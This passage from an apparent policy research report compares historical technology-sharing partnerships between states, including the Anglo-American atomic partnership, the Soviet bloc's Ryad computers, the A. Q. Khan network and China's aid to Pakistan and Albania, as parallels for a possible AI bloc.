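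By 1944 Germany was sending its best weapons to Japan by submarine, so mistrust had not kept it from sharing them. Mistrust and haggling do seem to have delayed the exchange, perhaps by three years, and by the time the partners agreed on terms the Allies controlled the sea. By then Germany was also losing the war and had less reason to protect its secrets. It had never had much to fear from a country as far away as Japan, which fits Kroenig's finding that suppliers are more willing to help states they could not easily threaten.

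Distance also limited what either side could learn. A submarine could carry drawings and a few passengers, but not the hundreds of specialists who had lived at Lipetsk. The last large German shipment to Japan left in spring 1945 on the submarine *U-234*, with uranium oxide, a dismantled jet fighter and several engineers. Germany surrendered while the submarine was at sea, and its crew gave themselves up to the US Navy.

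### Britain and the United States: a broken promise and its repair

Two physicists in Birmingham, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, calculated in March 1940 that a small amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Britain began a research project and for a while led the field. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in 1941, British officials were reluctant, partly because they thought they were ahead. The Americans soon overtook them, and in the winter of 1942–43 limited the information they shared to what Britain could use during the war. Each country thus held back when it believed it was ahead.

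Churchill and Roosevelt repaired this break with the Quebec Agreement, which they signed in secret on 19 August 1943. They agreed to pool their work, never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information about it to other countries without each other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain could draw from the work after the war. In a further note in September 1944, they promised to continue full cooperation after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it.

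About two dozen British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, where they helped design the bomb, and others worked elsewhere on separating uranium. American officials kept the British out of the plutonium works at Hanford, so Britain learned more about designing a bomb than about making the material for it. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, was a Soviet spy, though the British did not discover this until 1950.

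The promise of post-war cooperation lasted less than two years. The Senate passed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 June 1946, the House passed it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, and President Truman signed it on 1 August. The Act, also known as the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced it, put atomic energy under civilian control and made it a crime to share secret atomic data with any foreign state, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement, because Roosevelt had never shown it to them. McMahon later said he would have written the law differently if he had known about it.

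In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb. In January 1948 Britain and the United States replaced the Quebec Agreement with a weaker arrangement. Britain gave up its say over American use of the bomb and agreed to let the United States have more of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for limited exchanges of information. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

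Cooperation recovered slowly. Congress loosened the law in 1954, and a few years later the United States began supplying the Royal Air Force with bombs that stayed under American control. In October 1957 the Soviet Union alarmed Washington by launching *Sputnik*, the first satellite. British scientists successfully tested a hydrogen bomb that November. Congress amended the law again in the summer of 1958, and on 3 July the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Between 1962 and 1991 Britain carried out 24 nuclear tests at the American site in Nevada. The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date that had forced them to renew parts of it every few years.

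### What the comparison says about regime type

The table counts the two German–Soviet periods separately, because Germany had a different kind of government in each.

| Partnership | Governments | Deepest transfer | Main reasons for holding back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Soviet Union, 1921–33 | Democracy with a secretive army; one-party state | Joint work on new weapons | Fear of exposure | Germany left when it could rearm at home |
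| Germany and Soviet Union, 1939–41 | Two dictatorships | Samples, drawings and machinery | Mistrust and wartime shortages | Germany invaded |
| Germany and Japan, 1940–45 | Two authoritarian states | Licences, drawings and samples | Payment disputes, then losses at sea | Both lost the war |
| Britain and United States, from 1943 | Two democracies | Joint bomb design | Post-war advantage and secrecy | US law ended it in 1946; the 1958 agreement still runs |

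Technology transfers were deepest between Britain and the United States and between Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union, and shallower between authoritarian governments. Regime type could explain this pattern, but so could a common enemy. Germany and the Soviet Union both wanted to destroy Poland and the order that the victors of 1918 had created. According to Johnson, they lost their main motive for cooperating once they had partitioned Poland and Germany had defeated France. Britain and the United States, by contrast, faced Germany and Japan together, and then the Soviet Union.

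Johnson adds the case of Britain and France, which counts against regime type as an explanation for how well allies cooperate. Both were democracies that had won the First World War, yet they barely cooperated for most of the next twenty years. France saw Germany as the main danger, while Britain also worried about Japan, Italy and its empire. In 1938 British naval leaders withheld basic technical information about the German navy from France because sharing it would have gone against an agreement Britain had made with Hitler.

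The British and American record also shows that a democracy can break a promise as thoroughly as a dictatorship. Britain and the United States took twelve years to restore full sharing after 1946. Hitler and Stalin resumed theirs after six years, and needed only a few months once Hitler wanted an agreement. A ruler who answers to nobody can repair a partnership quickly, but can end it just as quickly. In 1940 the Soviet trade minister, Anastas Mikoyan, had to refer many questions to Stalin, so the partnership depended on the intentions of two men.

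The British and Americans eventually gave their cooperation a firmer legal basis. The Quebec Agreement was a secret bargain between two leaders, and it had no defenders in Congress because hardly anyone there knew of it. The 1958 agreement rests on an act of Congress. It has stayed in force under thirteen presidents, and officials and laboratories in both countries have long worked under it. This supports DiGiuseppe and Poast's argument that later leaders find ratified commitments hard to undo, but laws that block cooperation can be hard to undo too. An earlier act of Congress had cut Britain off, and supporters of cooperation needed more than a decade to change it.

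The repair had other causes besides law. By 1958 Britain had its own hydrogen bomb, so the United States risked little by sharing designs with it, and *Sputnik* had made a capable ally more valuable. In the sharing model, L had fallen and B had risen. But a recipient's own success does not always bring a supplier back. The Soviet Union did not resume helping China after China's 1964 nuclear test, because by then the two governments were rivals.

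Three pairs are too few to show how often authoritarian partnerships fail, or to separate the effect of regime type from those of geography, war and a shared language, but one clear exception is enough to refute a sweeping claim. Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union show that governments with opposed ideologies can share advanced technology, and the Act of 1946 shows that democracies do not always keep their word. It is harder to tell whether institutions made the British–American partnership last, because the two countries had a common enemy from the start. The best evidence that they did is that the agreement continued after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons, so the two countries had not entirely lost the opponent that had brought them back together.

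## The Soviet bloc's joint computer programme

In December 1969 the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland agreed to build a family of computers together. All six belonged to Comecon, the Soviet bloc's trade organisation. They named it the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials, and many people knew it as Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". The designers wanted it to run software written for System/360, the IBM computers that dominated the Western market.

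This programme is probably the closest historical parallel to an AI bloc, because its members divided up computer production and followed a common standard. It lasted about two decades, far longer than Soviet advisers stayed in China, but its computers always lagged years behind IBM's.

### Choosing IBM's standard

Before IBM announced System/360 in 1964, a customer who outgrew one computer usually had to rewrite its programs for the next. IBM gave a range of small and large machines the same architecture, meaning the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. Patents did not cover an architecture, and other engineers could reproduce it with their own circuits.

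Most Soviet computers of the 1960s could not run each other's programs, and users had to write much of their own software. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture so that Soviet users could run existing IBM programs. This account comes from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977 to 1990. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, dates the decision to about 1964, when a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences leaked it. Either way, Moscow had chosen a standard before it began recruiting its allies in 1968.

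Some of the bloc's countries were reluctant. According to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979), Poland wanted to continue with its ODRA computers, which used British technology, and Czechoslovakia had its own programme. Romania preferred French help and built its Felix computers under a French licence. It joined the bloc's programme a few years later but contributed little. East Germany was the keenest on IBM's architecture, which its engineers were already copying.

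In August 1968, while the governments were still negotiating the joint programme, Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Moscow nevertheless made concessions to get its partners to take part. It let Czechoslovakia contribute a computer that was only partly compatible with the others, and Hungary contribute a small one of French design.

### How the partners divided the work

A deputy head of the Soviet state planning committee always chaired the commission that ran the programme, and a Soviet engineer always led its council of chief designers. The council assigned each country computers to build, and most countries also specialised in some peripherals, such as printers and disk drives. The table combines details from Goodman, Przhijalkovskiy and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). The export shares are CIA estimates for 1971–75.

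| Country | Computers | Specialities in peripherals | Main users of its computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Most models, including the largest | Many types | Soviet users |
| East Germany | ES-1040, later ES-1055 | Tape drives | About a third went to the Soviet Union |
| Hungary | ES-1010, from a French design | Graphics devices | About 80% went to the Soviet Union |
| Bulgaria | ES-1020, with Soviet help | Disk drives | Mainly Bulgarian users at first |
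| Czechoslovakia | ES-1021, largely its own design | Console typewriters | Czechoslovak users |
| Poland | ES-1032 | Line printers | Polish users |

Nearly every installation Goodman could find out about combined peripherals from several countries. Sharing know-how was harder. The Soviet Union could see almost anything it wanted in most of Eastern Europe, but kept much of its own work, including some on Ryad, from its partners. Projects went well when the council could split them into separate parts, but Przhijalkovskiy writes that attempts to put engineers from several countries in one team mostly failed.

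The Soviet defence ministry also gained final control over the designs, despite Hungarian and Czechoslovak objections. It required the equipment to survive shocks of fifteen times the force of gravity, which made the computers heavier and more expensive. The ministry bought no more than 20% of them, so civilian customers paid most of the added cost.

In 1974 the commission added a second family, the SM, for smaller computers. The commission took the SM's architecture from the PDP-11, a popular machine made by the American company DEC, for the same reasons it had chosen IBM's.

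### Production and the lag behind IBM

Soviet officials hinted in 1971 that users would have 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers by the end of 1975. The CIA estimated that the six countries actually built about 1,700, of which 1,370 were Soviet. Even that estimate was probably too high, because Przhijalkovskiy gives a total of 1,025 for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria. Those two countries then built 5,195 in 1976–80, 5,465 in 1981–85 and 5,231 in 1986–90. They made 16,919 Ryad mainframes in all, while IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970.

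The table compares the dates at which Western firms and the Soviet bloc reached three stages.

| Stage | Western date | Soviet bloc date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System/360 and its first Ryad equivalents | 1965 | Serial production in 1972 | About 7 years |
| IBM's next family, System/370, and Ryad-2 | 1970–71 | First models finished in 1977 | 6–7 years |
| Logic built from large-scale chips | 1976, at Amdahl and Fujitsu | One tested model in 1988 | 12 years |

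These gaps are minimums, since the copies often lacked features of the originals. System/370's main new feature was virtual memory, which lets a program use disk space as if it were main memory. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) reports that the Soviet Ryad-2 computers shipped in late 1979 had no software for virtual memory. The CIA's 1977 report put Soviet computing roughly ten years behind the West, whereas the 1980 report estimated a gap of about seven years for general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. The 1980 report also predicted that the gap would grow, and the gap in chips did grow.

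Quality varied a lot between countries. An American manufacturer that examined the East German ES-1040 found it very reliable, but the medium-sized Soviet models overheated, and dust got into their disk drives. Early Ryad computers typically had only about a quarter of the planned memory. Soviet factories earned bonuses mainly for the number of processors they built, so managers had little reason to care about peripherals or repairs. The CIA estimated that running a computer took 150 to 200 percent more staff in the Soviet Union than in the West.

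### What export controls and spying changed

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, but the controls had little effect on software. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, and several Comecon countries had legally bought System/360 computers with their software, which also let them take part in SHARE, IBM's main user group. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals.

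Covert purchases also helped. The CIA reported in 1977 that the Soviet Union had secretly obtained an unknown number of System/360 computers in the 1960s, and that East Germany had acquired at least major parts of one. But the 1980 report judged that IBM's public and confidential documents had helped more than examining the hardware. Adapting the operating system took the Soviet bloc about as long as IBM had taken to write it. East Germany spent at least 7,000 person-years bringing the ES-1040 to the prototype stage, even though it was copying a proven design.

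Chip production was much easier to restrict. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) found that CoCom had kept the Soviet Union from buying a complete chip factory, although much equipment had got through. Washington also blocked the sale of two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disk packs. France was more willing to sell, and a French company helped the Soviet Union build a $55 million plant in Minsk that made circuit boards for the entire programme.

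Chips were scarce within the bloc as well. The Soviet armed forces had first choice of the better ones, and the Soviet Union was unable or unwilling to supply its partners with enough. Hungary, Poland and East Germany used Western chips to fill the gap.

The Polish ES-1032 shows how much difference the chips made. Its designers used the full range of Texas Instruments chips, whose Soviet equivalents performed half as well, and fitted the machine into one cabinet, while comparable Soviet models took three. This broke a rule against using foreign parts that had no Soviet equivalent. After a dispute at the highest levels of government, the commission accepted the ES-1032 and amended its standards, but the Soviet Union never imported it. Soviet engineers still learned from it, and it prompted them to develop the ES-1022 and ES-1033, which became two of the most widely produced models.

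### Was copying IBM a mistake?

Some Soviet computer scientists opposed the choice at the time. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the powerful BESM-6, thought large and small machines would solve different kinds of problem and have little need to share programs. In 1969 Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer, proposed switching to the versions of IBM's design sold by ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany. Both firms were ready to help Soviet engineers, and their technology was easier to obtain than IBM's. That December the radio industry minister and senior scientists rejected his proposal, and Rameev left the programme. They kept to the IBM version because much of the work on it was already under way and IBM's software was better.

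Levin defends the decision. He writes that the government never provided the hard currency for a British or German licence, and that the two companies later fell further behind IBM. In the essay's second part, he adds that the designers copied only the architecture and developed their own circuits. Levin and Przhijalkovskiy both spent years on the programme and had reason to defend it, but Goodman, an outsider, also described the result as functional duplication rather than an exact copy.

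Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi are the best evidence that copying IBM's architecture did not by itself cause the lag. They also built IBM-compatible computers, and by 1976 Amdahl and Fujitsu were using denser logic chips than IBM. Soviet chip makers could have done more to keep up, but for years they refused to produce such chips because each computer needed hundreds of types in small numbers, and the planning system made these unprofitable.

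But copying did limit what the programme could achieve. The designers could not start on a feature until IBM had revealed it, so they were bound to finish later than IBM, and by choosing a proven design each time they avoided taking risks of their own. The CIA's 1973 report had predicted that Soviet industrial practices would keep the design unchanged while IBM improved its own. Rameev's strongest argument was probably that ICL and Siemens had offered to help. Experience at China's steel plants had shown that equipment and documents could not replace training by experienced engineers, though it is uncertain whether the bloc could ever have paid for such training.

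### Why it lasted and how it ended

The Soviet Union was by far the largest producer and customer, which gave its partners a strong reason to stay. Bulgaria began building fourteen factories in the hope of exporting to it. Western computers cost hard currency, which Comecon countries lacked, and CoCom barred the export of some of the best ones. Leaving also became harder as users accumulated programs for Ryad. Poland and Romania had Western licences, but these did not give them another market as large as the Soviet one.

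In the sharing model's terms, q was low because Moscow had shown in Czechoslovakia that it would use force to keep an ally. Comecon had no agreed exchange rates, so governments still haggled over the price of each product, and Soviet officials sometimes used pressure to settle it. By the 1980s some members were losing interest, but deliveries between members kept growing.

The programme began to break down before the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1988 a factory in Penza refused to start making the first computer with large-scale chips, saying it lacked money and equipment. In the second half of 1989 the government stopped funding a major model in the next series, Ryad-4. Comecon governments moved their trade to hard currency at the start of 1991 and dissolved the organisation later that year. Partners that had relied on selling to each other now had to compete with Western firms, and Bulgaria's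 computer industry almost disappeared.

The end of the Soviet Union also disrupted supplies from Lithuania, where a factory in Vilnius made the chips for the newest model, the ES-1130. Przhijalkovskiy's figures include only three mainframes completed after 1990. Because the Ryads were compatible with IBM computers, customers could switch easily. About 1,500 users replaced their Ryads with cheap second-hand IBM machines, and former employees of the programme set up companies to transfer the old software.

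This collapse was hard to foresee from production figures, since output in 1986–90 was only 4% lower than in the previous five years. Most of those computers went to customers who had no practical alternative, so output depended more on Soviet control of the market than on whether customers would have chosen a Ryad. An AI bloc could be stable for the same reason if its members could not buy leading AI chips elsewhere. One dominant state might then keep it going for many years without ever producing a frontier model.

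## Partnerships among smaller and unequal states: Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Albania

The Soviet Union could hold its Comecon partners by force. China could not do that to Pakistan, nor could North Korea do it to Iran, yet both partnerships have lasted for decades. They are less famous than the Sino-Soviet split because they have not broken up in a public quarrel and because the partners hid their most important transfers. Leaving them out would make authoritarian partnerships look more fragile than they are. Pakistan is an imperfect example because it has alternated between military and elected governments, but its army has had great influence under both.

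### China and Pakistan

China fought a border war with India in 1962, and Pakistan fought India in 1965. When the United States stopped selling arms to India and Pakistan over the 1965 war, China became Pakistan's main arms supplier. A 1968 State Department paper found China willing to "overlook ideological factors" in dealing with Pakistan (National Security Archive, 2004). China gave Pakistan generous interest-free loans. The Pakistani military had apparently let Chinese visitors examine its American F-104 fighters, breaking its agreement with the Pentagon.

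India tested a nuclear device in 1974. According to a 1983 CIA estimate presented in Burr (2013), *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, China first verbally promised to help Pakistan that same year and made a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976. The estimate raised the possibility that China had since supplied a fairly complete weapon design.

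Pakistan had uranium-enrichment technology to trade with China. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch company on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He went home in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). Khan later wrote that he had briefed Chinese nuclear officials in Beijing in September 1976, while there for Mao's funeral. According to his account, reported by the Deccan Herald, Chinese experts then came to his research centre to learn the technology, and Pakistanis helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China. In return, China gave Pakistan a weapon design, 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and the uranium gas that centrifuges process, according to Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

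Khan had a motive to present all this as state policy, because Pakistan had made him take the blame for selling nuclear technology abroad. China has always denied helping Pakistan build a bomb. But by 1983, long before Khan told his story, the State Department had concluded that China was helping Pakistan produce bomb material and perhaps design a weapon.

China's willingness to share so much fits Kroenig's explanation of nuclear help fairly well, since a Pakistani bomb would constrain India and take little away from China. Pakistan was much weaker than China, its army faced India, and high mountains cover the border between Pakistan and China. In the sharing model, B was large and L was small. The Soviet Union in the 1950s, by contrast, was arming a neighbour with three times its population. Some Chinese participants at a 1992 arms control conference in China also argued that if nuclear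 weapons had kept the peace between Washington and Moscow, India and Pakistan deserved the same chance.

*China and International Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Hiim 2018) compares China's policies towards Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. It explains them by the recipient's strategic value, outside pressure, and the risk that China's competitors would respond by changing their own nuclear status or doctrine. That risk may help explain why China refused North Korea the help it gave Pakistan. A North Korean bomb could lead Japan and South Korea to want their own, while India had already tested a device.

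Outside pressure on China to stop helping Pakistan's nuclear program worked slowly. China wanted American reactors, but Congress would not allow their sale until a president certified that China was not spreading nuclear weapons. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but in 1995 a Chinese firm sold Pakistan magnets for enrichment equipment. In May 1996 China publicly promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. President Clinton issued the certification the following year, although leaked intercepts suggested that a Chinese company had kept negotiating with Pakistan for months after the promise. American officials had known about China's earlier weapons help for decades and never imposed direct sanctions on China for it, according to Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help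 in nuclear weapon research*.

China also exported missiles to Pakistan in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service briefing. The service's 2026 update quotes a State Department finding that Chinese entities were still supplying restricted items to missile programmes in Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Syria in 2018.

As the nuclear help declined, China and Pakistan began developing a fighter together. Quwa (2017), a Pakistani defence publication, dates the first memorandum for the JF-17 to 1995. *A Story of JF-17 Program* (Hider, 2025) says American sanctions had pushed Pakistan to seek a replacement for its ageing fleet. The partners signed a development contract in 1999, and Pakistani air force staff trained in China in design, manufacturing and flight testing. The first prototype flew in Chengdu in 2003. The trained staff then set up production at the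 Pakistan Aeronautical Complex, which completed its first JF-17 in November 2009 and has since built more than 150.

This goes beyond licensed assembly, because Pakistanis helped develop the aircraft and learned alongside experienced engineers, as Chinese workers had at Baotou's steel plant. Hider is a retired Pakistani air commodore and writes with obvious pride, so he may overstate how much of the design was Pakistani. The aircraft also depends on a Russian engine. The Pakistan Air Force displayed a model of a successor in November 2024, according to *Pakistan unveils JF-17 PFX fighter* (Bokhari, 2024), a report for the defence publisher Janes. How much of the successor Pakistan can develop without China will be a better measure of what Pakistan has learned.

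Pakistan still depends on China for arms despite joint production. In 2021–25 China supplied 80% of Pakistan's imports of major arms, and Pakistan took 61% of China's exports of them (George, Djokic and colleagues 2026, *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*). Russia lost control of its Su-27 technology to China, which wanted to replace Russia as its supplier. Pakistan has a much smaller arms industry than China and has kept buying Chinese weapons.

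### North Korea's missile customers

North Korea copied Soviet Scud missiles and became a leading exporter of ballistic missiles in the 1980s. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report, describes these exports as a major source of hard currency. Iran bought Scuds during its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, along with the means to produce them. Most analysts also regard Iran's longer-range Shahab-3 as a version of North Korea's No Dong missile. Iran therefore went from buying finished missiles to producing them in about a decade, with a much poorer country as its supplier. Both countries now also supply Russia, but few public documents record what they have exchanged with each other since.

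Pakistan was a less obvious customer, because it shared no enemy with North Korea and was often an American ally. But the two had traded conventional arms since the 1970s, and both had helped Iran during its war with Iraq. Serious missile cooperation seems to have begun with Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto's visit to Pyongyang in 1993. Pakistan bought No Dong missiles and based its own Ghauri on them.

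By the mid-1990s Pakistan was short of foreign currency, but it could offer North Korea centrifuges. These would give North Korea a second way to make bomb material after it froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 agreement with the United States. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and press reports said that Pakistan had traded centrifuge technology for missiles.

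Pakistan denied transferring nuclear technology to North Korea. In March 2003 the United States sanctioned A. Q. Khan's laboratory and a North Korean company, but only for trading missiles. The State Department told Congress that the facts on nuclear transfers did not warrant sanctions. Khan confessed to nuclear sales in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him immediately. Musharraf said that month that investigators had found transfers only to Iran and Libya, but he admitted in his 2006 memoirs that North Korea had also received centrifuges.

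It is well established that the technology reached North Korea, but less clear that it was payment for missiles. The most direct evidence is a letter to Khan dated July 1998 and signed by Jon Byong Ho, who managed North Korea's arms trade. It asks Khan to hand over agreed documents and components so that the aircraft bringing missile parts can carry them back to North Korea. It also mentions payments to senior Pakistani military figures. Khan gave the letter to a British journalist, and the *Washington Post* published it in 2011. The officials it names called it a fake, and the newspaper could not verify Khan's account of the deal, according to the German broadcaster DW.

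An anonymous specialist in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) judged the letter genuine, partly because some of its contents hurt Khan. Khan had blamed foreign middlemen and Pakistani military intelligence, while the letter presents him as the main organiser and military intelligence as an obstacle. This is good evidence that Khan didn't forge it, but it doesn't show whether the payments took place. Musharraf always insisted that Pakistan had paid cash for the missiles. The specialist accepts that this may be true, but thinks the missile factory North Korea built in Pakistan was probably part of a swap.

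### How Libya exposed the Khan network

Khan also sold to other governments through a network of middlemen and workshops. One of the inspectors who entered Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2003 was a former colleague of Khan's from the European programme. He recognised the centrifuges as copies of machines he had worked with nearly thirty years earlier. The journalist Gordon Corera tells the story in the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006).

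Libya then supplied the fullest evidence. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, whose leaders were already negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States. On 19 December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, and it opened its sites and records to inspectors.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) traces Libya's purchases. Khan offered centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya decided it lacked the skilled people to use it. A deal around 1990 brought drawings and some components, which Libyan officials thought poor value. After new contacts in 1995, Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Large shipments of parts began to arrive in December 2002, but they did not include the rotating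 parts. Companies or individuals in thirteen countries, including Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Malaysia, helped make or ship the equipment.

After two decades of effort, Libya had enriched no uranium and could not make weapon components. Pakistan and North Korea had engineers who could use foreign designs, but Libya had very few.

The documents Libya handed over included bomb plans with Chinese text. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reported that China had given the plans to Pakistan in the early 1980s and that Khan's network had resold them. The plans were the first conclusive evidence linking China to Pakistan's weapons programme.

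The resale also shows a risk that the sharing model omits. The model counts a loss only when a partner becomes a rival, but Pakistan stayed friendly and China's secrets still got out. Suppose the partner, or someone working for it, passes the technology on with probability s each year, causing the supplier a loss of M. Sharing is then worthwhile only if B exceeds roughly qL + sM. If q is 1% and L is 40, the risk of rivalry adds only 0.4 to the yearly gain a supplier needs. If s is 5% and M is 20, the risk of leaks adds another 1. A trusted but careless partner can therefore be a greater risk than a careful one that may someday turn hostile.

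IAEA inspectors also found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic files, which, like model weights, are easy to copy and pass on.

### China and Albania

Albania, a small communist state, fell out with Moscow in 1961 and turned to China. China Hands' *Beyond Stalinist Solidarity* (2026) puts Chinese aid for Albania's 1961–65 plan at more than 555 million roubles, much of it for heavy industry and infrastructure. Biberaj's *Albanian-Chinese Relations 1962-1969* describes the relationship as an unequal alliance held together by outside threats, ideology and aid.

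Albania gave China political support in return for aid. In 1966 its leaders joined China in publicly condemning Western imperialism and the Soviet leadership. They disliked most policies of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, but praised it to protect the relationship. Chinese aid grew even while the campaign was disrupting China's economy. In 1971 Albania co-sponsored the United Nations resolution that gave China's seat to the government in Beijing.

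China then came to depend less on such support. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and Enver Hoxha, Albania's ruler, resented the opening to the United States. After Mao died in 1976, China's new leaders had no personal stake in the friendship. From July 1977 Albania publicly attacked Chinese foreign policy without naming China. A year later China sent a diplomatic note ending its economic aid and military ties. NZPA-Reuter's dispatch *Albania-China ties cut* described a quarrel between 2.5 million Albanians and their only ally, the 800 million Chinese.

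According to *Revolution*'s *Chinese Revisionists Trail in Khrushchev's Path* (1978), China recalled its experts from Albania on 7 July 1978, left factories half-finished, refused to hand over blueprints and revealed details of its military aid. *Revolution* was the newspaper of an American communist party that took Albania's side and had reason to stress the likeness to the Soviet withdrawal from China in 1960. Neither country disputed that China had ended the aid, but China accused the Albanians of ignoring its experts' advice, including at a blast furnace, and Albania said the accusations were invented.

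Albania was far more dependent on its supplier than Pakistan was, yet it started the public quarrel with China. Its dependence let China hurt it but did not make it comply.

### What kept partners together

| Partnership | Common enemy | Balance of power | What the supplier received | Secrecy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Pakistan | India | China far stronger | Enrichment know-how, arms sales | Nuclear help secret, JF-17 public | Continues after six decades |
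| North Korea and Iran | United States | Iran larger and richer | Hard currency | Mostly secret | Has lasted since the 1980s |
| North Korea and Pakistan | None | Pakistan larger | Cash, probably centrifuges | Secret | Missile and nuclear trade apparently stopped after exposure |
| China and Albania | Soviet Union, and the United States until the 1970s | China vastly stronger | Political support | Industrial aid public, military aid secret | Hostile break after 17 years |

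A common enemy helped but was neither necessary nor enough. North Korea and Pakistan traded without one, while China and Albania were both still hostile to the Soviet Union when they parted. An imbalance of power doesn't explain the outcomes either, since China was much stronger than both Pakistan and Albania, yet the outcomes differed. What suppliers received in return fits the four cases better. Pakistan and Iran gave their suppliers technology or money that was hard to get elsewhere. Albania gave praise and votes, which lost their value once China had its UN seat and better relations with Washington. Four cases can't prove this, but it matches Shen and Xia's argument that Khrushchev helped China while he needed Mao's political support.

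All four partnerships, even Albania's, lasted longer than the roughly ten-year average for alliances that had ended in Leeds and Savun's data, so none supports the claim that authoritarian partnerships are usually short-lived. Counting conventional arms sales, and assuming that North Korea and Iran still cooperate, the four add up to roughly 150 partnership-years with one hostile ending, or about 0.7% a year. At the 2.7% annual violation rate for treaty alliances, there would have been about four. The 0.7% rate is too low to use in a forecast, since two of these partnerships are well known because they lasted, and failed attempts at secret cooperation may have left no trace.

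Secrecy probably helped the partners by sparing them foreign pressure, but it leaves outsiders dependent on intelligence. Much of what is publicly known about the nuclear and missile transfers comes from heavily censored American reports or from Khan, except for the IAEA's work in Libya, which drew on equipment, shipping papers and interviews. Burr notes that the CIA's 1979 review of China's help to Pakistan had no hard evidence. In 1982 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan could have five to ten enriched-uranium weapons by the end of 1986, but it barely had one in 1987. In 2002 the CIA expected a North Korean enrichment plant to be working as early as mid-decade, but by late 2006 few observers thought one was, and North Korea did not show one to foreign visitors until 2010. American intelligence was right that both countries were building these programmes but predicted their success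 too early, so its reports are a better guide to who was cooperating than to how much the recipients had learned.

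## What China, Russia, Iran and North Korea transfer to one another now

Historians can read the 1959 letter in which Soviet leaders withheld the sample bomb from China. No such archive is open on current transfers among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so researchers rely on other evidence. That evidence shows shipments of goods more clearly than technical help, because machine parts usually leave a customs record while advice on missile guidance leaves almost no trace.

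| Source | What it shows well | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data | Trade in chips, machine tools and chemicals | Goods sent through third countries or under false labels; anything sent as a file. Russia stopped publishing detailed figures in 2022 |
| Parts recovered from weapons | Who made a component, and roughly when | Who sold it, and whether the maker knew; weapons that never reach a battlefield |
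| Leaked contracts | Prices, quantities and training plans | Whether the parties carried out the deal; altered or forged pages |
| Satellite images | New factories, ships and containers | What is inside them |
| Spying prosecutions | Which secrets a state guards from its partner | What the partner really obtained, since the trials are usually closed |
| Counts of cooperative events | How often governments meet and announce deals | How much each event matters; secret transfers |

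The standard data on arms sales, from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, cover only major weapons such as aircraft and missile systems, so they leave out Chinese chips used in Russian missiles.

### Counting 72,000 "collaborations"

An often-quoted figure for cooperation among authoritarian states is the roughly 72,000 events recorded since January 2024 in the *AuthCollab Index*, a database belonging to Action for Democracy, an American non-profit that promotes democracy. The group's March 2026 report, *Mapping the Global Autocratic Ecosystem*, draws on the index. The Council on Foreign Relations' *As Democracy Falters Worldwide, Authoritarians are Winning* (2026) quotes the report's argument that regular forums and congresses make cooperation easier and more lasting. Kurlantzick's *The Iran War Is Highlighting—and Expanding—Authoritarian Collaboration* cites the 72,000 events as a sign of how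 serious the threat is.

The index uses language models to find cooperative events in published sources and sort them into seven categories, including finance, propaganda, and military and technology. Diplomacy is the largest category. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, diplomacy and legislation make up 40.6% of the events that involve Russia, and military cooperation makes up 14.8%. Those shares imply that Russia took part in about 20,600 events, roughly 3,000 of them military. The military count includes events with all of Russia's partners, not only China, Iran and North Korea, and the index can give a delegation's visit the same weight as a large shipment of shells.

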